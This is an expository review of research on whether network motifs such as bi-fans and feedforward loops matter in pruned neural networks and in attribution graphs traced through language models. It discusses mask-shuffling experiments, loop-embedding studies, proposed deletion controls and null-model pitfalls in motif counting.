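Changing a network's wiring and measuring its performance can show whether the network needs a motif. When researchers shuffled the connections of pruned image networks within each layer, accuracy often stayed the same, so those networks did not need their particular wiring. Building certain loops into a network can make it more resistant to noise, but that does not explain why motifs appear during ordinary training. Nobody appears to have tested whether deleting the motifs of a trained feedforward network does more damage than deleting similar connections elsewhere.

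### Shuffling masks within layers

A mask shuffle moves the ones in each layer's mask to random positions before the network trains or retrains. Like the layered null and Zahn and colleagues' random networks, it keeps the number of connections between each pair of layers. It changes all finer structure, including the units' degrees and the numbers of bi-fans and diamonds. If the network then learns equally well, its learning did not depend on the original finer structure.

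But the shuffled network still contains motifs. Suppose a mask has 200 bi-fans and its shuffled versions have 155 on average. If the shuffled versions were as accurate as the original, that would show that the extra 45 are unnecessary, but accuracy might still depend on some of the 155 that result from layering.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, shuffled masks from three pruning methods:

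- SNIP chooses the mask before training. It keeps the connections that seem to affect the error most, judged by multiplying each weight by its gradient (the rate at which the error changes with that weight).
- GraSP also chooses the mask before training, but tries to preserve the flow of gradients through the network.
- The lottery ticket method trains the full network, keeps its largest weights, and resets them to their starting values before training again.

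Shuffling did not lower accuracy for any of the three pruning methods. Su and colleagues also chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data. These networks did as well as those with masks chosen using the real data. These results matter most for the lottery ticket masks, which come from trained networks. Any wiring the task had produced in them gave no measurable advantage once the weights were reset to their starting values.

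The researchers then set the share of connections to keep in each layer, mostly larger in early layers than in late ones, and chose which connections to keep at random. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for a 32-layer network with skip connections. Without pruning, the network reached 94.62%.

| Mask | Weights before the final training | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 98% pruned |
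|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNIP | Initial | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
| GraSP | Initial | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
| Lottery ticket | Initial | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Random, with set shares per layer | Initial | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| From the trained network | Trained | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |
| From the trained network | Trained, then shuffled within each layer | 92.38 | 91.29 | 88.52 |

The random masks were never more than 0.2 points below the best of the three selected ones. The share of weights kept in each layer could matter far more. In another network, VGG19, lottery ticket pruning that removed 98% of the weights left accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing, while random masks with sensible shares reached 92.45%.

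These networks are convolutional, which makes the shuffle a weaker test of motifs than it looks. Their equivalent of a unit is a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, and usually nine weights connect one channel to another. If a random mask keeps 10% of the weights, 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% of channel pairs are still connected, and about 14% of all possible bi-fans between channels are present. At 98% pruning, those figures fall to 17% and less than 0.1%. Unchanged accuracy is more informative at 98% because the shuffled mask contains far fewer bi-fans.

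### Does wiring matter once the network has trained?

The last two rows of the table seem to show that it does. A network that kept its trained weights as well as its mask scored 1.5 to 1.9 points higher than the lottery ticket. Shuffling those weights among the surviving connections lowered its score by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Su and colleagues conclude that randomly changing the wiring of such a network makes it perform worse.

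But the shuffle did not change the wiring, so the mask and every motif count that ignores weights and signs stayed the same. The drop shows that trained weights are useful in the positions where they were trained. Shuffling the mask would also misplace or discard trained weights, so a loss of accuracy there would not be enough to show that the network needs its wiring.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* has the same difficulty. It tested SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning on four image networks, with three or five runs of each experiment. Shuffling preserved or improved accuracy when the methods chose masks before training, but lowered it when magnitude pruning chose the mask after training. One of the networks could lose 93.1% of its weights after training and still match its unpruned accuracy. At that sparsity, a shuffled mask would keep only about 7% of the large weights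 that the original mask kept, so the network would start retraining without most of what it had learned.

Shuffling was bound to make no difference to magnitude pruning before training, because within each layer this method amounts to random pruning, and shuffling only replaces one random mask with another. The method's useful information is the variance of each layer's starting weights, which determines how many connections the layer keeps. When the researchers gave every layer the same variance, the method did no better than random pruning.

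That argument doesn't cover SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, which rely on more than the size of a weight. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer a partial explanation. They found that shuffling the masks or drawing new weights hardly changed the distribution of the remaining weights in each layer.

SynFlow also shows how shuffling can affect accuracy by changing the degrees. It scores each connection by the strength of all the paths that run through it. Once a channel loses some of its connections, the rest lie on fewer paths and are more likely to be removed too, until the whole channel disappears. In one network, SynFlow removed 69% of the channels, and shuffling reduced that to 3.5%. At very high sparsity, shuffling improved accuracy in this network and one other. The researchers attribute the improvement to the recovered channels,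 an explanation that doesn't require bi-fans or diamonds.

The best evidence that a trained network's wiring matters comes from combining its final mask with weights from early in training. On one network, the final mask with weights from step 1,000 reached an accuracy that magnitude pruning did not match until step 25,000. Su and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment of this kind, in which shuffling the mask lowered accuracy at high sparsity. Weights from so early in training have learned little, so the drop is harder to attribute to lost learning. However, the mask could help because it selects useful inputs or weights that are about to grow, rather than because of its motifs.

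A more recent method suggests that wiring can matter near the start of training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a search for good masks at or soon after initialisation. On CIFAR-10, its masks consistently beat their shuffled versions, especially at high sparsity. They kept roughly the same share of each layer's connections as masks from other methods, so the advantage seems to come from which connections the search chose. The 2020 results evidently reflected the pruning methods available at the time.

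A better test for motifs would give every mask new random weights, so that shuffling could not destroy learned weights. It would compare a trained network's mask with two altered masks, one fully shuffled within layers and one shuffled by swaps that keep every unit's degree. If the original outperformed only the fully shuffled mask, the degrees would be enough to explain its advantage. If it outperformed both, some finer feature of the wiring would have to matter, and bi-fans and diamonds would be reasonable candidates.

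### Building loops into a network

Zhang and colleagues studied networks that contain chosen motifs from the start. They compared coherent feedforward loops, in which the direct route from A to C and the route through B have the same overall sign, with incoherent loops, in which the two routes have opposite signs. As a control, they used the collider, the converging pattern from the earlier sections, which lacks the connection from A to B.

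A simple calculation suggests why the signs might matter. Let a be the weight from A to C, w the weight from A to B, b the weight from B to C, and s the slope of B's response at its current input. A small change in A changes C's total input by a + b × w × s times that amount. If all three weights have size 1, a is positive and s is 0.5, the factor is 1.5 for the coherent loop, 0.5 for the incoherent loop and 1 for the collider. The coherent loop therefore amplifies an error in A, while the incoherent loop partly cancels it.

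The incoherent loop can also produce more kinds of response. Suppose a is 1, b × w is −4, and B responds steeply in the middle of its range but hardly at all at the extremes. C's input then changes with A at a rate of 1 − 4s, where s is the slope of B's response. This rate is negative where s exceeds 0.25 and positive where s is smaller, so C's input rises, falls and rises again as A increases. In a coherent loop, C's input can only move in one direction, provided B's response never reverses.

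Across 882,000 motifs, Zhang and colleagues found that incoherent loops could represent more and were numerically more stable, while coherent loops favoured regions where the output changes steeply. Zhang's *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks* describes how the team arrived at the study's design. The team began with programs that evolve a network's wiring and weights together. Some of the resulting networks learned faster and tolerated noise better, and these differences seemed to depend more on the networks' structure than on the details of the program.

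However, the team had almost no control over which motifs the evolved networks contained, so they built a database of separate motifs and sampled their weights. This sampling was too coarse to capture the small updates of gradient descent, so they added a second analysis that followed motifs through gradual changes. The reviewers then asked for a link between single motifs and whole networks, and the team did 97,240 training runs on networks with fixed wiring.

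These fixed networks are the study's most useful evidence about cause, because the experimenters chose the loops instead of letting training form them. Networks built from coherent loops moved towards the steepest regions first, while those with incoherent loops learned more evenly. The incoherent networks also handled noise better during and after training, on tasks ranging from classic control problems to biology, chemistry and medicine. KAUST's *Bio-inspired network structures for next-generation AI*, an account from Zhang's university, explains that a network cannot yet separate signal from noise early in training, so noise is more likely to misdirect one that moves quickly towards the steepest regions.

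The two loops have identical wiring, so a motif search that ignores signs would count them as the same pattern, even though only one helps with noise. A strictly layered network can contain neither loop. Its nearest equivalent is a diamond whose two routes have the same or opposite signs, and the same calculation applies if we add up the two routes. We don't yet know whether diamonds would show the same difference in training.

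*Functional building blocks of neural networks* reports that embedding different mixtures of 13 motifs in a recurrent network can selectively make it more robust or more flexible.

### Can motifs predict what a network can learn?

For *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, the researchers Tom Talpir and Elad Schneidman trained every possible wiring of four units on every possible task with four yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Four units have 12 possible connections, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 networks. The four inputs can be combined in 16 ways, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tasks. They trained each network on each task ten times, from different starting weights, and counted it as passing if any run got all 16 answers right.

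Talpir and Schneidman then tried to predict the share of tasks that each network could learn. The number of connections alone predicted this poorly, but the counts of all 16 three-unit types gave almost perfect predictions. Most of that accuracy came from the numbers of connections, two-unit cycles and three-unit cycles.

The near-perfect result is less impressive than it sounds because four units contain only four sets of three, so the motif counts nearly describe the whole network. They also already include the other three numbers. The test may also have been too easy. Talpir and Schneidman fitted the predictions on half of the networks and tested them on the other half, but the 4,096 networks include only 218 different wirings once we ignore the units' names. Unless identical wirings were kept in the same half, almost every test network had the same wiring as a network used for fitting.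 Holding out entire wirings would show whether motifs can predict the ability of a network whose wiring is new.

The researchers tested this more directly in their larger networks by changing the number of cycles. These networks had 10 input units and up to 90 others, and learned random tasks with 10 yes-or-no inputs. Ordinary random networks did much better than networks without cycles. Adding three-unit cycles at the same density improved accuracy further, except in the largest and densest networks, which already had many three-unit cycles.

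Cycles might help only by letting signals reach more units. To test this, Talpir and Schneidman built networks without three-unit cycles in which each input could reach as many units as possible within the three steps allowed. These networks did poorly, often worse than the plain networks without cycles. Better reach should not hurt, so the construction may have damaged something else, which makes these networks a doubtful control. Another design without cycles, which forced the inputs to connect widely, recovered part of the lost accuracy. Reach therefore seems to account for some, but not all, of the benefit of cycles.

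### Why useful motifs may not appear in ordinary training

Training may be unable to produce a useful pattern because the network's design rules it out. For example, a feedforward network can't contain short cycles, however much they would help, and a strictly layered network can't contain incoherent loops.

Even when the architecture allows a pattern, training favors it only if it lowers the error on the training data. A loop that protects against noise helps little when the data are clean. Gradient descent also starts from one set of random weights and improves them in small steps, so it may settle on an adequate arrangement before it reaches a better one. An experimenter who builds a network by hand can put the loops in directly, without relying on training to find them.

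A pattern's value may also differ between kinds of network. In *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?* (2026), 50.4% of the feedforward loops in model gene networks were coherent before evolution, compared with 51.9% after evolution without noise and 71.6% after evolution with noise. Noise therefore favoured coherent loops in these models, whereas the results from artificial networks might suggest that it would favour incoherent ones.

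To test whether usefulness makes a motif common, a researcher would have to vary how useful the motif is and then train the networks as usual. They could train networks with skip connections on the same task with different amounts of noise, keeping the mask fixed. They would then compare the share of incoherent loops with the share after shuffling the signs of the weights between each pair of layers. If the share rose above its shuffled level as the noise increased, usefulness would be a plausible cause. If it stayed level, the built-in advantage would be weak evidence about how trained networks get their motifs.

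### Deleting motifs from a trained network

A deletion experiment asks whether a finished network is using its motifs. For bi-fans, it could work like this:

1. Train and prune a network, and count how many bi-fans each connection belongs to.
2. Delete a set of connections that belong to many bi-fans.
3. In a second copy of the same network, delete an equal number of connections that belong to few bi-fans. Match them to the first set by layer, size of weight, and the degrees of the units at both ends.
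4. Compare the rise in error in the two copies before any retraining, then repeat with other sets and other trained networks.

Each match rules out a different explanation. Most bi-fans in the 31-20-10-4 network lie next to the input, so without matching for layer, the experiment would largely compare damage near the input with damage near the output. Matching for weight is necessary because strong connections usually carry more of the signal. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) deleted connections from trained networks in bands of weight size, a practical way to form matched groups. It found no difference between deleting positive and negative weights, but other networks might differ, so I would also match for sign.

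Degree is the easiest factor to overlook. As the second section showed, a connection from u to v is the middle of (k_out(u) − 1) × (k_in(v) − 1) zigzags, and each becomes a bi-fan if the fourth connection is present. If that happens 20% of the time, a connection from a unit with 10 outputs to a unit with 20 inputs belongs to about 9 × 19 × 0.2 = 34 bi-fans. With three outputs and three inputs, it belongs to about 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Connections in many bi-fans therefore tend to run from units with many outputs to units with many inputs.

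This could bias the result either way. Deleting one of a unit's 20 inputs removes a twentieth of what it receives, while deleting one of three removes a third, so the bi-fans might look unimportant. But they might look essential if the network depends mostly on units with many connections.

Good matches will sometimes be scarce. When the small network has 124 random connections into its first hidden layer, they form about 136 bi-fans, so the average connection belongs to 4.4 bi-fans and few connections belong to none. At 3% density, the network has hardly any bi-fans to delete. A larger network would give the researcher more choice.

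If deleting the connections rich in bi-fans repeatedly did more damage than the matched deletion in many independently trained networks, that would be evidence that the networks use something about those arrangements. Equal damage would suggest that bi-fan membership adds nothing to what weight and degree already predict. It could also mean that so many bi-fans do the same job that losing some makes no difference, so the researcher should increase the number of deletions in stages. Retraining before measuring the error would instead test whether the network can learn to do without the deleted connections.

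A stricter version would test whether the four connections of a bi-fan work together. Suppose A and B both connect to C and D. The researcher deletes A → C alone, B → D alone, and then both. If each single deletion raises the error by one point and the double deletion raises it by two, the effects add up. The researcher would repeat this with control pairs that have similar weights and degrees but aren't part of a bi-fan, because A → D or B → C is missing. If the combined effect consistently differed from the sum in the bi-fans but not in the controls, the difference would be hard to explain by the strength of single connections.

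The kind of error a deletion causes can reveal more about a connection's function than the size of the drop in performance. *Autapses enable temporal pattern recognition in spiking neural networks* examined evolved networks that recognise signals in a set order. Deleting one connection from the input for signal B made a network that recognised A, B, C also accept sequences in which B was repeated. In a network for six signals, deleting the corresponding connection for B, C, D or E made the network accept repeats of that signal. Deleting a motif would be similarly persuasive if it removed the specific ability the motif was supposed to provide, while the matched deletion left that ability intact.

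Even then, the result would show whether the network uses the motif but not how the motif became common, because the network may have learned to use motifs that its layered architecture already supplied.

The closest recent experiments use simulated spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) compares deleting highly connected units with deleting equal numbers of units or connections at random. This controls for the amount removed, but it tests hubs rather than motifs. *Stochastic dynamics and synchronization in motif-based neuronal networks* (2026) tests motifs more directly by rewiring them while keeping the number and strength of strong local connections. The rewiring made activity less coherent for some motifs but not for others. The experimenters built in all of these motifs, and the paper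 notes that its results do not explain how such motifs arise.

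## Do circuits traced in language models face the same problem?

Counting motifs in circuits traced through a language model raises the same problem. The usual tracing method draws only one-way connections, lets them skip layers, and keeps the parts that influence the output. Feedforward loops would be common in the resulting graphs even if training did nothing to favour them. Testing a particular path gives stronger evidence of its function, because a researcher can interfere with one step and see whether the model's answer changes.

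### Attribution graphs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most are transformers. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a small feedforward network called an MLP processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total at each position that every later layer can use.

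An attribution graph describes how a model reached one prediction on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, units that tend to respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. Each edge is an estimate of how strongly one active feature directly influences another.

The features come from a substitute for the model's MLPs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained this substitute, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. They also held attention fixed at the values it took on the prompt, which makes the direct effects of features add up, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

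Replacing the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the largest transcoder built for it changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the activity that the transcoder misses, using error nodes that feed into other nodes but are themselves unexplained.

### A path with a shortcut

The best-known example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

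The two routes from Dallas to Austin form a feedforward loop, which is coherent because both routes promote the answer. Lindsey and colleagues note that this matches Uri Alon's classification of biological motifs. They report that features often influence one another through several paths of different lengths.

The loop in the language model matches the one in a cell only in its wiring. In a cell, a delay lets the loop filter out brief signals, but the graph describes a single pass through the model, which has no such delay. The loop might do something else useful in a language model, but its biological function is not a reason to think it does.

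Lindsey and colleagues tested the path through Texas in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step in naming the capital.

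Some successful interventions are much less informative. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a direct effect in the graph is "nearly forced" to reappear in the experiment, because both use the same fixed weights and attention. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, so the useful test is whether C and the output also change. The California swap was informative in this sense because it changed the answer.

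None of these interventions tests the loop as a unit. Suppressing Dallas disturbs both routes, while replacing Texas disturbs only the longer one. A researcher would also have to block the direct effect of Dallas on Austin, first alone and then together with the Texas route, to find out whether the two routes together do anything they don't do separately.

### Does the path depend on the tracing method?

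*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes very similar two-step circuits for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, traced from the model's own MLP units without a transcoder. The Texas step is therefore unlikely to be a product of the transcoder, although this method also relies on freezing parts of the model and discarding weak nodes.

Larger experiments have since added random controls. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) grouped features by concept and used them to redirect the answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For example, they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another. As a control, they intervened on random features outside the concept groups, using the same number in each layer.

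With the concept groups, 72.8% of 2,450 swaps between states produced the intended capital, compared with 0.7% for the random features and 4.2% for features chosen by their influence in the graph, without regard to concept. The concept groups also worked better than random features for switching the model's answer from one book author to another (77.8% against 0%), and likewise for company founders (41.7% against 7.6%) and painters (18.9% against 1.1%).

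Birardi and Paulo searched for the best combination of concepts and the best strength for each swap, which raises the success rates, but they ran a similar search for the random features. They also let attention respond to the intervention, so they did not force the direct effects in the way Ameisen and colleagues describe.

The intervention results are strong evidence that it matters what the features represent, not just how many there are and which layers they are in. They are not evidence about motifs, because the interventions change which features are active without rearranging the connections between them.

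### What the method builds into the graph

Influence in an attribution graph runs only from earlier layers to later ones, and from a token position to the same position or a later one. If node A can influence node B and B can influence node C, the ordering also allows A to influence C directly. Since the graph has no cycles, every triangle of connected nodes must be a feedforward loop.

The shortcuts also form easily, because each feature adds to the residual stream and any later feature can take input directly from it. Ameisen and colleagues note that the stream connects practically all features to some degree, even those that are never active together. If 55 nodes were placed in a single order and each connected to every later one, they would form C(55,3) = 26,235 feedforward loops and no open chains. The result of a motif search therefore depends on which connections the researcher drops,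 as it does in a small trained network.

The pruning rule makes some patterns more likely to survive than others. It scales each node's incoming edges so that their sizes add up to one, multiplies these shares along every path to the output, and adds the products to get the node's influence. If A supplies half of B's input and B supplies half of the output's, A's influence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If A also supplies a fifth of the output's input directly, its influence rises to 0.45. All else being equal, a node with a shortcut is therefore more likely to survive pruning than one without.

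By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. For one prompt, this left 55 nodes, compared with 27 at a 70% threshold and 236 at 95%. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but about one in 500 edges, so the motif count covers only a very small part of the original graph.

The choice of transcoder also changes the graph, even when the model and its weights stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to one layer, with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers. The average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which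 the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer.

Even the type of motif can depend on what counts as a node. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe newer graphs from the group OpenMOSS that include nodes for attention. If the direct edge from A to C in a feedforward loop passes through attention, giving attention its own node H replaces that edge with A → H → C, which forms a diamond with A → B → C. A researcher could therefore report feedforward loops with one method and diamonds with the other for the same computation.

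### A motif count of 99 graphs

In an unrefereed blog post from February 2026, Michael J. Kenney searched 99 attribution graphs for motifs, using a tool that Lin and colleagues later featured among community projects. A forum rejected the post under its rule against work written with heavy help from a language model. Feedforward loops had a positive Z-score in every graph, with an average of 25.7, which could make the motif look like a learned building block. However, the post's results contradict its description of the null model.

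Kenney's post describes random graphs that keep every node's in-degree and out-degree and whose edges all point from an earlier layer to a later one. Neither these graphs nor the real ones can contain two-way connections, so the Z-scores for patterns with such connections are undefined. Yet the post reports average scores of −15 to −17 for the main patterns of this kind. It also reports that three-node cycles were rarer than expected in 98% of the graphs. Those scores are possible only if the random graphs contained backward edges or the program calculated the scores wrongly.

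The positive scores also contradict the description. With fixed degrees and no cycles, each extra feedforward loop means one fewer open chain, so the two Z-scores must be equal and opposite. Kenney reports average Z-scores of 25.7 for loops and 19.8 for chains, and the chain score is positive in 97% of the graphs.

Backward edges in the random graphs could by themselves produce high Z-scores for feedforward loops. One of Kenney's graphs has 69 nodes and 876 edges, and its Z-score was 19. If the nodes stood in a single order and the edges joined random pairs, always pointing forwards, the graph would contain about 2,700 feedforward loops on average. Random graphs of the same size whose edges could point either way would contain about 1,100, with a standard deviation of about 75. The forward-pointing graph would therefore have a Z-score of about 21 without any training, though comparing it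 with random graphs that kept its nodes' degrees would perhaps halve that.

The tool's code is public, so anyone who wants to use the scores can quickly settle the question by generating the random graphs for one real graph and counting their two-way connections. If they have any, the null model does not work as the post describes.

Correcting this would still leave the null model too loose, because it would keep the order of the layers but not the order of the tokens, and it has to keep both. If a node's layer and token position were unrelated, only about half of all pairs of nodes could be connected. Each allowed pair would then be twice as likely to have an edge, and any three allowed edges would be 2³ = 8 times as likely to occur together. About a sixth of all sets of three nodes could form a loop. The real graph would therefore contain about 8/6 times as many feedforward loops as random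 graphs that kept only the order of the layers, or about a third more.

Kenney also compared different kinds of task, such as arithmetic and creative writing, and found different scores for 11 of the 16 types of three-node pattern. Only six of the 16 types can occur in a graph without cycles or two-way connections, so at least five of the differences concern patterns that none of the real graphs could contain. The scores also rose with the number of edges (a correlation of 0.86), so tasks whose graphs have more edges would tend to score higher regardless of how those graphs are wired.

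Comparing tasks within one model is still promising because the architecture and weights stay the same, but the wording of the prompt also affects the graph. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of many prompts that set the same task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. None of the three models tested had a single circuit for the task, and the circuits changed systematically with the structure of the prompt. A fair comparison would need prompts that differ in what the model has to work out but have nearly the same length and sentence structure.

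### Tracing a model that has learned nothing

The missing control is an untrained model, and related work suggests that some methods might not distinguish it from a trained one. Sparse autoencoders, like transcoders, describe a model's activity using a small number of active features. According to Birardi and Paulo, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that standard measures of autoencoder quality, including scores for how easily the features can be interpreted, can be similar for trained and randomly initialised transformers.

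This can happen partly because an untrained transformer still responds to its input. The token "Texas" produces different activity from the token "Ohio" even when every weight is random, so a feature that responds only to "Texas" need not reflect anything the model learned. Birardi and Paulo designed their random-feature control with this problem in mind, but it compares features within a trained model, so it cannot show what the architecture would produce without training.

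For motifs, the control could work like this:

1. Make a copy of a trained model and shuffle the weights within each of its weight tables, which keeps their sizes but destroys what the model learned.
2. Train the same kind of transcoder on the original and on the copy.
3. Trace the same prompts in both, keeping equal numbers of nodes at each layer and token position and equal numbers of edges.
4. Compare both sets of graphs with random graphs that keep the layers, the token positions and the degrees.

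Fixing the number of nodes matters because influence may be spread over many more features in the shuffled model. The usual threshold, which keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence, would then produce a much larger graph, and the comparison would mostly measure the difference in size.

If the shuffled model had as large a surplus of feedforward loops as the trained one, the residual stream and the tracing method would be enough to explain the surplus. A larger surplus in the trained model would be evidence of learning, but it could still have a trivial cause, such as groups of near-duplicate features. Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital" on one prompt, all with positive edges to the same later nodes. If three such duplicates each connect to the same two features, and those two are connected to each other, they form three feedforward loops where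 a single feature would form one. Researchers should repeat the count after merging features with similar roles.

### Would weight-sparse transformers be a cleaner test?

Circuits traced in language models probably face the same problem, because the connections missing from the circuits are also missing from the model. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are exactly zero. Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such models, and Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* lets readers browse one that learned only Python code.

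Researchers can read such a model's wiring from its weights, without a transcoder, a cut-off or a particular prompt. Lin and colleagues describe a project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim that tests single connections by setting one non-zero weight at a time to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions change across many samples of code. The project's goal is to understand a weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters. Researchers could use the same procedure to compare weights that belong to many motifs with weights of similar size and position that belong to few. Lin and colleagues caution that the public release is not yet fully validated, so a motif study should start by checking it.

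The residual stream would still create feedforward loops. In these models, MLP units read from and write to separate channels of the stream. If unit A writes to a channel, B reads from that channel and writes to it, and C reads from it in a later layer, then A influences B, B influences C, and A also influences C directly. These four weights form a feedforward loop. Ten units in ten different layers that all read from and write to one channel have only 20 such weights but form C(10,3) = 120 loops.

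A null model should shuffle the actual weights, separately for reading and writing in each layer, and then recalculate which units can influence one another. Swapping connections between units would break up the groups that share a channel and make the loops look remarkable. One version of the null model would keep the number of weights on each channel, and another would let it vary. A surplus of loops against only the second version would mean that some channels have unusually many weights. Training might well have caused this, but the loops would then be a consequence of sharing a channel.

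The procedure that keeps most weights at zero could also affect the motifs, as pruning does in smaller networks. To separate its effect from the task's, researchers could train several models on ordinary Python and several on the same code with its tokens shuffled, using the same procedure and number of non-zero weights. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each token but removes most of the code structure a model could learn. If both groups had similar numbers of loops, learned code structure would not be needed to explain the loops. If the models trained on ordinary code had more, even relative to random networks with the same number of connections per channel, researchers would have good reason to delete those loops and measure how much worse the models perform.
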